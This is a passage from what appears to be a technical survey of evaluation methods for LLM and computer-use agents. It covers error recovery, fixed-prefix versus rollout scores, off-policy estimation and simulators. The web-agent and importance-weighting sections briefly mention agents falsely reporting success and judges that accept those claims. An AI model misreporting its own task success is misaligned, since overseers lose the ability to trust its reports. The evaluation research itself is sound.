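Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, made this comparison in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The insertions did not change the simulated house or use up any of the agent's remaining actions. The table shows the change in task success, in percentage points:

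| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failed actions | Neutral text | Extra loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

When three turns were inserted, neutral text caused about two-thirds as much loss as errors did. The extra loss from errors is small compared with the gap in ordinary runs, where Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without an error and 8.2% of runs with one. Harder tasks and wasted actions probably account for much of that gap. GPT-5.1 had a larger gap, 80.5% against 33.3%, but these figures don't show how much of it the errors caused.

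Evidence on reasoning tasks is less encouraging than the running-sum result. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The models' new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check fully removed the effect, so a mistake may still influence a model that has recognised it.

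Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic agent tasks by reading descriptions of failed runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These figures show how often agents got stuck repeating mistakes, but not whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, which would require a comparison run.

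### Conversations that take a wrong turn

A model can also go wrong by answering before it has all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

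Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance was 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording had little effect. The gap between a model's best and worst runs more than doubled, while its best runs were only 16% worse. The models often guessed at missing details, gave an answer too early and then relied on it. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others.

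The researchers conclude that models that take a wrong turn do not recover, but their main experiment does not isolate the effect of the wrong turn because it also spreads the information over several messages. A further test helps separate the two. GPT-4o scored 90.9 with all the pieces in one message, 59.1 with the pieces spread over a conversation, and 76.6 when a final message in that conversation repeated everything. The repetition therefore recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points lost, although it also gave the model another attempt. The remaining 14.3-point loss must come from the earlier conversation, whether from its length, the model's own wrong answers or both.

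Deleting the model's earlier replies tests their effect more directly. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), this raised the accuracy of six video-understanding models by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Wrong earlier replies also biased later answers, but some of the accuracy loss remained after deletion, apparently because the question was still split over several turns.

Newer models have not generally closed the gap. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average drop of 36.3 points across eight models when the same task is spread over several turns. A large loss is not inevitable, however, since GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks in every multi-turn condition.

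### What inserted errors cannot show

Inserted errors may affect later steps differently from an agent's own errors. A program can insert wrong numbers at random, whereas an agent's mistakes tend to be plausible and to occur on inputs it finds hard. The agent may also have written down reasoning that supports its mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues tried to insert errors into histories with written reasoning, changing only the answer left reasoning that contradicted it. A model may also notice that someone has altered its history.

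*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that ten models did worse as the number of wrong answers in their context grew, even when those answers were chosen at random. The paper predicts that a model's own errors do more harm, but it also notes that a model that has just failed may be unable to solve the problem. In that case, a second failure is not evidence that the first one influenced it.

Simple tasks leave out much of what happens in tool use. In the running-sum task, the model gets no feedback that its last total was wrong. When a web agent makes a wrong click, it usually sees the result, but the click may also have changed something the agent can't undo.

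A decline in performance during a rollout can also come from missing context, as in some robotics tests. Robots that learn from demonstrations often succeed more if they carry out several planned actions before looking at the scene again. The usual explanation was compounding error, since a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift off course. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that missing context mattered more in their tests.

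Zeng and colleagues' robots saw only the last two camera frames, while the people who demonstrated the tasks could remember much more. A robot that copies a human pause, for instance, cannot tell from two frames how long it has been waiting. They replaced the people with automated demonstrators whose actions depended only on information the robot also had. In all four simulated tasks, the robots then did best when they made a new decision at every step.

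On a furniture-assembly task, the researchers also tried to reduce compounding error directly by adding demonstrations and by using a version of DAgger in which an expert corrected failed runs. Neither changed the best number of actions per decision by much. Compounding error did matter when the robot learned from only 100 demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations that imitated human pauses and repetitions, robots that saw 12 to 20 frames and decided again after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best robots that saw two frames carried out six actions per decision and succeeded 90.6% of the time.

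The same check works for LLM agents. If an agent gets worse late in a run, the evaluator can restore any instructions or results that the software dropped from the history and repeat the step. If accuracy returns to normal with the earlier errors still in the history, missing context was the main cause.

### Measuring a recovery rate

The share of correct next actions after an error is not a recovery rate, because a repair can take several steps. To measure recovery, the evaluator has to let the agent continue from the error in a working environment:

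1. Run the agent on ordinary tasks and mark its errors, including those in runs that succeeded.
2. Save the history and the state of the environment just after each error.
3. Restore each saved state several times and let the agent continue for a fixed number of steps.
4. Record when the agent repairs the error, whether or not it goes on to finish the task.

The saved history must match the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from them. They then checked up to three entries that were still missing or wrong.

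With the original history, the models got 50% of these entries right. Adding a note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while a neutral note of the same length left it at 51%. When the researchers edited the history to show the correct value as already entered, but left the wrong one in the environment, accuracy fell to 44%. An evaluator who corrects the history but not the environment may make recovery harder. Some of the entries had nothing to do with the original error, so the 50% is not a recovery rate.

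The agent also needs a chance to discover the mistake. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same inserted error and end the same way, even though only one agent received information that contradicted the error. Evaluators should report these cases separately, because an agent that ignores a clear warning has a different problem from one that never looks for a warning.

For each step $j$ after the error, let $m_j$ be the number of continuations in which the error is still unrepaired and $k_j$ the number in which the agent repairs it at that step. The recovery rate at step $j$ and the share of errors repaired within $n$ steps are

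$$\hat{r}_j = \frac{k_j}{m_j}, \qquad \hat{R}_n = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-\hat{r}_j)$$

Suppose an agent repairs 40 of 100 errors at the first step, 12 of the remaining 60 at the second and 2 of the remaining 48 at the third. It repairs 54% in total, but its repair rate falls from 40% to 20% to 4%. The two-state model with a constant rate of 40% would predict a total of 78%.

The recovery rate also depends on the mix of errors. The agent in the earlier example repaired 45 of its 50 wrong clicks and none of its ten wrong payments, which gives a recovery rate of 75%. A test with equal numbers of both errors would give 45%. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools at once, combines errors from real runs with inserted errors of 14 types. Inserted errors help cover rare cases, but the evaluator should weight each type by how often the agent makes it in ordinary use.

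Ordinary rollouts can be used to check the result of a prefix test. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on customer-service and tool-calling tasks, and found that the agent later repaired 18.7% of its faulty steps. It repaired every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. If the same agent had a much higher repair rate in a prefix test on the same tasks, the test's errors would probably be easier to repair than the ones the agent usually makes.

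## Checking whether fixed-prefix scores predict rollout success

Bounds such as the GUI-Libra theorem are too loose to show whether a model that scores better on single steps will also do better on full rollouts. An evaluator has to measure the relationship by scoring the same models both ways and comparing the results.

### Running the check

Each model $i$ gets a step accuracy $x_i$ from the fixed-prefix test and a success rate $y_i$ from the rollouts. The Pearson correlation measures how closely these pairs follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation uses the models' ranks instead, so it shows whether the two tests put the models in the same order.

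Neither correlation measures how much rollout success differs between models with different step accuracy. If every model's success rate were exactly a tenth of its step accuracy, both correlations would be 1, but a ten-point lead in step accuracy would mean only a one-point lead in rollout success. The evaluator should therefore also fit a line, $y = a + bx$, and report its slope and the typical error of its predictions in percentage points.

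Both tests should use the same software around the model. Yang and colleagues found that adding a module that summarises each step raised Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate on AndroidWorld's phone tasks from 27.0% to 36.5%. An evaluator who used the module only in the rollouts would be comparing two different agents.

Rollout scores also contain errors. With 115 tasks, a success rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns of further errors from faulty websites, virtual machines and checking programs. Random errors in rollout scores make their correlation with fixed-prefix scores look weaker than it is.

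Which models to compare depends on the decision, because the two tests can agree across unrelated models but not across checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different points in its training), or the reverse. Someone choosing a model to buy needs to compare unrelated models, while a developer deciding when to stop training needs to compare checkpoints.

### How a high correlation can mislead

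Suppose an evaluator tests two checkpoints from each of three models:

| Model | Earlier checkpoint: step accuracy | Earlier checkpoint: task success | Later checkpoint: step accuracy | Later checkpoint: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 42% | 4% |
| B | 60% | 32% | 62% | 26% |
| C | 80% | 62% | 82% | 54% |

Across all six checkpoints, step accuracy and rollout success have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83. These correlations are high because the three models differ greatly in strength, and both tests separate strong models from weak ones. But when choosing between two checkpoints of the same model, a developer who picks the one with the higher step accuracy gets the worse agent every time.

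The evaluator can detect this problem by subtracting each model's average from its checkpoints' scores before calculating the correlation. In the example, the Pearson correlation then falls from 0.98 to −0.96.

The same thing can happen without checkpoints. If $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the models' step accuracies and $s_e$ is the typical error of the line's predictions, then

$$r = \frac{b\,s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}}$$

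Adding a few very weak models increases $s_x$ and so raises the correlation, even though the line predicts no better than before.

### Web agents

SeeAct, a GPT-4V agent from early 2024, was the first that people judged on Mind2Web's tasks on live websites as well as on recorded pages. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explains why the recorded pages were not enough. A recording contains only parts of each website, so an agent cannot explore. Recordings also go out of date, and of 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks, 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference trajectory.

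Xue and colleagues created Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They tested six agents, and at least two people judged each run. Four of the agents, including SeeAct, completed 28% to 31% of the tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%, and OpenAI's Operator completed 61%.

Developers had reported success rates of nearly 90% for recent agents on WebVoyager, an earlier test on live websites. Xue and colleagues found that many of its tasks were easy: a simple program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark failed rollouts as successful when the agent reported success. Since two rollout tests can disagree this much, a weak correlation between fixed-prefix scores and rollout success does not always mean that the fixed-prefix test is flawed.

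Xue and colleagues did not score the six agents on recorded pages, but Yang and colleagues tested 13 other agents both ways. They measured step accuracy on their corrected version of Mind2Web and task success on Online-Mind2Web. The Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.73, but it falls to 0.43 without the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and to 0.20 without the two weakest. Step accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of task success among the remaining 11 agents.

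Some of the reversals are large. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 44.9% of steps right and completed 13.5% of the live tasks, while GPT-4o, with UGround locating its targets on the screen, got 36.2% of steps right and completed 24.3%. The success rates are uncertain because they average the results of two AI judges. One judge put GUI-Libra-8B's success rate at 19% and the other at 37%.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports later results on Online-Mind2Web, from 22 evaluations of 12 models using two agent programs, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 with SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with Browser-Use and 36.7% with SeeAct. Websites change, so these scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

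*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that computer-use agents have since surpassed people on many standard benchmarks. An evaluator would therefore need to repeat the comparison with current agents. If most of them score near the top of either test, their scores on it will differ little, and the correlation between the two tests will be low even if both measure the same ability.

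### Phone agents

The link between step accuracy and task success looks stronger for phone agents. Yang and colleagues report 17 agents' step accuracy on AndroidControl-v2, with only the goal given, and their task success on AndroidWorld. The correlation between the two is 0.84. On the fitted line, each extra point of step accuracy goes with 1.3 extra points of task success, and the line's predictions are typically off by about 7 points.

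With errors of that size, a small lead in step accuracy is weak evidence of a lead in rollout success. If two agents differ by two points in step accuracy, the line predicts a 2.6-point difference in rollout success, and the agent with the higher step accuracy has only about a 60% chance of succeeding more often in rollouts. With a ten-point lead, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures assume that the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed.

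GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o with UGround had almost the same step accuracy (57.3% and 57.0%), but GUI-Libra-3B completed 25.2% of the AndroidWorld tasks and GPT-4o with UGround completed 42.6%. Larger leads in step accuracy predicted better rollouts more reliably. Each of the four GUI-Libra agents beat the model Yang and colleagues trained it from by 9.5 to 20.9 points in step accuracy and by 12 to 22 points in rollout success.

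Yang and colleagues also studied checkpoints. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by rewarding actions that matched the recorded ones. In some runs, they added a KL-divergence penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training rewards rose at a similar rate with and without the penalty, but without it the agents eventually got worse on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, even as their rewards kept rising.

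The correlations between the checkpoints' step accuracy and their AndroidWorld success were as follows:

| Checkpoints | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.76 | Not reported |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes step accuracy a better guide to task success, but the evidence is only suggestive. The published p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. With so few, the 95% intervals for the Pearson correlations run from about 0.68 to 0.97 with the penalty and from 0.15 to 0.87 without it. If the checkpoints were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

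Each group also contains checkpoints from both models. If the larger model did better on both tests throughout, that difference would raise the correlation, as in the example with models A, B and C. Computing the correlation separately for each model would show whether step accuracy can identify the best checkpoint within one run.

A change in training can also move the two scores in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues changed how the 3-billion-parameter model learned from demonstrations by adding examples without written reasoning and giving more weight to the actions. This lowered its step accuracy on AndroidControl-v2 from 45.7% to 44.5% but raised its success rate on AndroidWorld from 5.2% to 13.0%.

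Using step tests to decide whether an agent should reason before acting seems especially risky. Qu and colleagues found that the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before acting matched 55.0% of recorded actions across five sets of phone tasks, compared with 60.4% for the version that answers directly. In Yang and colleagues' rollouts, a 3-billion-parameter agent completed 25.2% of AndroidWorld phone tasks with reasoning and 12.2% when trained and run without it. In step tests, the version without reasoning was slightly more accurate on web pages (43.4% against 42.7%) but less accurate on phone screens (48.7% against 55.8%), so the phone step test correctly predicted which version would do better in the phone rollouts.

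Qu and colleagues found that, across six models, a semi-online step score correlated more strongly with AndroidWorld success than the ordinary fixed-prefix score did. In semi-online scoring, the history includes the model's own earlier outputs where these match the reference.

Six models are too few to establish how much stronger it is. With six models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Qu and colleagues also fitted quadratic curves, which have three adjustable coefficients. Such a curve explains 40% of the variance on average when fitted to six points with no underlying relationship, so a good fit is weak evidence. The researchers describe the semi-online score as an approximation, not a substitute for rollouts.

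### Desktop agents

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for offline testing of computer-use agents. Its test, AgentNetBench, contains 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS, averaging about 18 steps each. Annotators removed redundant actions and listed several valid actions for each step.

Wang and colleagues compared the results with success on OSWorld-Verified, a set of rollout tasks on computers running Ubuntu. When agents had at most 15 steps, success was proportional to step accuracy raised to a fixed power (a power law). The formula for independent, fatal errors has the same form. The researchers expected the two scores to agree best under a low step limit because it leaves an agent few steps to repair its mistakes.

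Five models have published scores on both tests:

| Model | Step accuracy | Success, 15 steps | Success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

The correlation between step accuracy and success rate with a 15-step limit is 0.96, but much of it comes from the gap between the two Qwen models and the other three. OpenCUA-7B has higher step accuracy than OpenAI's agent but a lower success rate. The difference in their success rates grows from 1.7 points with 15 steps to 4.8 points with 100, as one would expect if OpenAI's agent were better at using extra steps to recover from mistakes.

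Training data probably contributed to the reversal. Wang and colleagues trained their OpenCUA models on other tasks from the same collection as the test tasks, and they say this match gives their models relatively high offline scores. OpenAI's agent did not have this advantage. A fixed-prefix test is therefore a poor way to compare an agent trained on similar recordings with one that was not.

Step accuracy is a poor estimate of the task success rate, as the Qwen results show. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose a valid action at two-thirds of the steps but completed fewer than one task in 20. Its step accuracy was only six percentage points below that of OpenAI's agent, which completed about six times as many tasks.

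### Self-driving cars

Researchers who work on self-driving cars have studied the question for longer. They call a test "open-loop" if it uses recorded driving and "closed-loop" if the program does the driving. Closed-loop tests on real roads are dangerous and expensive, so most studies use a simulator.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car through a town and tested each at 11 points in its training. The offline score was the average error in steering angle on an expert's recorded drives. The online score was the share of 25 trips that the car completed. They measured the correlation between the two scores after leaving out the half of the results with the worst offline scores, so it did not depend on obviously bad models.

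They first measured the mean squared error on images from a single forward-facing camera. Its correlation with driving success was only 0.39, ignoring the sign. They then changed the recordings and kept the error measure the same:

| Recorded images | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two cameras facing 30 degrees left and right | 0.77 |

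The side cameras show roughly what a car sees when it points in the wrong direction, and the disturbances force the expert to show how to recover. Both changes test the model in situations that follow its own mistakes. A fixed-prefix test for an LLM agent could similarly include histories with wrong clicks and error messages.

A correlation of 0.77 is about as high as one could reasonably expect. Codevilla and colleagues also compared their online measures with each other. Success rate correlated at 0.77 with the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. That distance correlated at only 0.44 with the average share of the route completed.

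Changing the error measure also strengthened the correlation with success. On the forward camera's images, mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. A measure that checked only whether the model steered left, right or straight had a correlation of 0.65. The thresholded relative error, which counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the expert's angle by at least a set fraction of that angle, had a correlation of 0.64. The last two measures ignore many small deviations that a car can tolerate. Giving more weight to errors at high speed brought no improvement over the absolute error.

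Averages capture rare fatal mistakes poorly. Codevilla and colleagues describe two models with similar average prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The model that crashed had made a large error in one turn on the recorded drives, but this hardly affected its average over thousands of images.

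The researchers also checked whether they could use the offline scores to choose the best model, which is a more practical test than a correlation. They made 12 comparisons, each between two to four models that differed in one design choice, such as the amount of training data. The model with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10 comparisons, and the model with the lowest mean squared error drove best in six. Random choice would have been right in about four.

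Those better measures correlated less strongly with online performance in a harder test. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used 36 longer routes with complex traffic, and their models controlled speed as well as steering. Their main online measure, the driving score, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Across 82 models, the correlation with this score was 0.56 for the thresholded relative error and 0.22 for the measure of steering direction.

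Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an ordinary average of the model's errors mainly reflects easy moments. Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain. They run the model on the same input several times, each time with different random parts of the network switched off, and use the variance of its predictions as the weight. The weighted measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, which rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained models.

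These figures may somewhat overstate how well the measure would work in practice. It combines several errors using weights that Aich and colleagues optimised, and it may do worse on models they did not use to set those weights. Many of the 82 models were also copies that they had deliberately impaired by switching off 10% to 30% of the network. Including impaired copies widens the range of driving ability, which raises the correlation, but a developer would not have to choose between such copies. In tests with a small remote-controlled car on longer routes, an unweighted error correlated more strongly with the driving score than the weighted one.

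### When a fixed-prefix score can stand in for rollouts

An evaluator can choose between two agents using fixed-prefix scores alone if earlier rollouts of similar agents have shown how large a lead must be to predict better performance on full tasks. On Yang and colleagues' phone tests, an agent would need a lead of about 13 points in step accuracy for 95% confidence that it is also better on AndroidWorld. With a smaller lead, the evaluator can still discard weak candidates early, but choosing among the rest requires running them on full tasks.

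This margin applies only to agents like those used to measure it, meaning agents that use the same software, perform the same kind of task and have had similar exposure to the test's recordings. Task length matters too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* notes that an episode in the original OSWorld has about 30 actions, whereas the median task in its successor takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent that rarely has to recover from a mistake in 30 actions may have to recover many times in a longer task.

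The answer key should accept every valid action, and some of the histories should contain mistakes. Otherwise, the score may favour an agent that imitates the annotator over one that recovers well.

Rewarding an agent for matching recorded actions can raise its fixed-prefix score without making it better at completing tasks. Developers should therefore run full rollouts at several checkpoints in each training run to check that fixed-prefix scores and rollout success still move together. They should repeat this check after any change to how the agent reasons or remembers earlier steps.

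Some questions require rollouts, however well fixed-prefix scores correlate with rollout success. Converting a fixed-prefix score into a success rate requires a line fitted to earlier rollouts, and that line may be wrong by many percentage points for a new kind of agent. The score also cannot show whether an agent notices its own errors or what side effects it leaves behind. These studies do not show whether fixed prefixes can predict how often an agent will misbehave, since they measured only how well agents perform.

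## Methods between fixed prefixes and full rollouts

A fixed-prefix test discards what the agent did before the tested step, while a full rollout needs a working environment for the whole task. Five methods fall between the two, and they differ in how much of the agent's own behaviour they use. Importance weighting uses the least, because the agent never acts. Semi-online evaluation, pseudo-simulation and learned simulators use progressively more. Branching uses the most, because the agent continues by itself in the real environment from a saved state.

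### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation uses trajectories from one agent to estimate how a new agent would perform. Its classic form gives more weight to trajectories that the new agent would have been likely to produce.

Let $\pi_b$ be the agent that made the recordings and $\pi_e$ the agent under test. An agent with policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

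where $P$ is the probability that the environment returns result $o_t$. The environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so these terms cancel when the evaluator divides one agent's probability by the other's:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T, \qquad r_t = \pi_e(a_t \mid h_t)\,/\,\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The estimated success rate of the new agent is the average of $w(\tau_i)\,Y_i$ over the recorded runs, where $Y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. This estimate is correct on average. The evaluator can compute it without an environment, using only the probability that each agent gives to each recorded action. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

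The trouble comes from multiplying the ratios across steps. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the run gets a weight of about 38. If the ratio is 0.8 at each step, the weight is about 0.01. The first run then counts over 3,000 times as much as the second, although the agents differ only slightly at any one step.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the variance of such estimates grows with the average squared weight. Suppose the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. The average squared weight over $T$ steps is then $1.04^T$, so 1,000 recorded runs carry about as much information as 460 ordinary rollouts for a 20-step task, but only 20 for a 100-step task. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, they carry about as much information as 12 rollouts for a 20-step task.

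Language agents can differ far more than this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured the weights on four tasks after replacing half of the new agent's actions with random ones. The weights spanned about 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One estimator, which combined weights with learned predictions, returned values as large as $6 \times 10^{20}$ for a score that cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents such values, but a single run can then determine the estimate.

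This test was unfair to importance weighting, which requires the old agent to have some chance of doing whatever the new one might do. The recorded agents had no chance of taking any action but their most probable one. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more recordings does not solve this. If the old agent never falsely reports success, a million of its runs will give no information about how often the new agent does.

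The software that turns the model's text into commands complicates the weights. In one of Liu and colleagues' recordings, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when the agent was already there. The software found no matching command and sent the agent to a cabinet instead. Calculating an exact weight would require the total probability of every text that the software turns into the same command.

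Some estimators avoid the long product by comparing how often the two agents take each action in each state, much like the ratio behind $C$ in the GUI-Libra theorem. This helps if different runs pass through the same states, but not if the state includes the full history, because the probability of reaching a history is itself a product over all the earlier steps.

### Semi-online evaluation

In semi-online evaluation, the agent answers every step of a recorded task, and some of its answers stay in the history. Qu and colleagues use the following rule in GUIEvalKit. Let $\tilde{a}_j$ be the agent's action at an earlier step and $\tilde{z}_j$ its written reasoning. The entry for that step is

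$$e_j = \begin{cases} (\tilde{a}_j, \tilde{z}_j, o_j^*) & \text{if } \tilde{a}_j \text{ matches } a_j^* \\ (a_j^*, o_j^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before answering step $t$, the agent receives the task and the entries $e_1$ to $e_{t-1}$. If its action matches the recorded one, it leads to the recorded screen, so the evaluator can keep the agent's output without a phone. After a mismatch, the evaluator substitutes the recorded action and continues.

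*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the agent's own output but stops the test at the first mismatch. It reports progress (the share of a task completed before the test stops) and success rate. If the file-copying agent calls `cp` too early at step 2 but would match the reference at the other four steps, it scores 80% under GUIEvalKit's rule. Under *UI-S1*'s rule, the test stops at step 2, so the agent completes only one step of five and fails the task.

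Stopping the run at a mismatch treats every mismatch as a fatal error, while substituting the answer key's action removes the mismatch's consequences. Under both rules, the agent never sees the result of its mistake, and a valid alternative counts as an error if the answer key omits it.

Keeping the agent's own output raises average scores modestly. All eight models that Qu and colleagues tested matched more actions with semi-online histories than with recorded ones, by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points. The effect on individual steps can be much larger, in either direction. GUI-Owl-7B gained 1.9 points on average, but in a separate analysis with repeated sampling, its chance of choosing the recorded action rose by an average of 45 points at the steps where it increased and fell by an average of 39 points where it decreased. The model's own output helped most when it came from the steps just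 before the tested one.

Lu and colleagues' results show that the stricter rule can separate models that score similarly with recorded histories. With those histories, AgentCPM-GUI-8B got 69.2% of steps right and UI-S1-7B, which Lu and colleagues trained, got 68.2%. In the semi-online test, AgentCPM-GUI-8B made 17.1% progress and UI-S1-7B made 32.4%. Their success rates on AndroidWorld's live phone tasks were 16.4% and 34.0%, respectively.

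The rule can also give misleading scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B made only 17.8% progress, about the same as AgentCPM-GUI-8B, but succeeded on 31.5% of the AndroidWorld tasks. It may have recovered from mistakes or taken valid routes that weren't in the recordings. Lu and colleagues report that progress and AndroidWorld success correlate closely ($R^2$ of 0.934), but the 11 entries with both scores in their main results give an $R^2$ of only about 0.6.

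Each history depends on earlier answers, so the evaluator must run the steps of each task in order but can run different tasks in parallel. Lu and colleagues' training experiments suggest that an evaluator should choose carefully what replaces a wrong answer. When they inserted the correct action without reasoning after every mismatch, the trained agent succeeded on 34.5% of AndroidWorld tasks. Success fell to 24.0% when they added reasoning written by another model.

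### Pseudo-simulation

Unlike semi-online evaluation, pseudo-simulation can test the agent in situations slightly off the recorded path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues developed it for driving programs that plan four seconds ahead (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

Before testing any program, they rebuild each recorded scene in three dimensions and render what the cameras would have seen from other positions. The positions lie around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, at half-metre intervals up to two metres to either side and every five metres along the road. The test then has two stages:

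1. The program plans from the real camera images. A simplified simulation carries out the plan without further input from the program, giving a score $s_1$ and an endpoint $\hat{x}$.
2. The program makes a new plan from each of the prepared positions $x^i$, and each plan gets its own score $s_2^i$.

The second-stage scores count for more if their starting positions are close to the endpoint of the program's own first plan:

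$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A program that would drift to the left therefore gets a score based mainly on how it drives from positions on the left. The researchers set $\sigma^2$ to 0.1. If distances are in metres, a view half a metre from the endpoint has 29% of the weight of a view at the endpoint, and a view one metre away has less than 1%.

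Across 83 driving programs, this score had an $R^2$ of 0.8 with full-simulation results, compared with 0.7 for the best one-stage test. It required an average of 13 plans per scene, while an eight-second simulation required 80. Preparing a scene took one to two hours of computing, but the scene could then be reused to test any number of programs.

The 83 programs were variants of five basic designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 unrelated programs would. The comparison supports the two-stage scoring, but it does not test whether the rendered images are realistic enough, because the programs received the true positions of other vehicles instead of camera images.

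Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the rendered images separately, using a program trained only on real ones. It scored 62.3 on the original views, 61.0 on rendered copies of those views and 44.2 on rendered views away from the path. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar positions rather than the artificial images.

The method assumes that the prepared positions include those the program would reach. It also gives the program a movement history taken from human driving, not from its own mistakes. The program gets only one chance to correct its course, so the method can miss a fault that builds up over several corrections.

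For a language agent, an evaluator could similarly prepare histories that each contain a mistake and the resulting error message, then weight each history by the probability that the agent makes that mistake.

### Learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts how the environment would respond to any action the agent takes, so the agent can complete a whole run without using the real environment. Some simulators, including one that OpenAI uses, have an LLM write the tool results as text. Liu and colleagues object that an early wrong word can affect the rest of such a result. Their simulator, ADWM, generates each result as a whole.

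ADWM uses diffusion, a technique common in image generation, in which a model starts with random noise and removes it in stages. After training on recorded trajectories, it simulates a run as follows:

1. It takes the opening observation of a recorded run and compresses it into 64 numbers.
2. An adapter turns the numbers into input that the tested LLM can process in place of text, and the LLM chooses an action.
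3. The simulator starts with 64 random numbers and removes the noise in 50 stages, guided by the history and the action. The result stands for the next observation.
4. Two small networks estimate the score so far and whether the run has ended. If it has not, the LLM chooses its next action.

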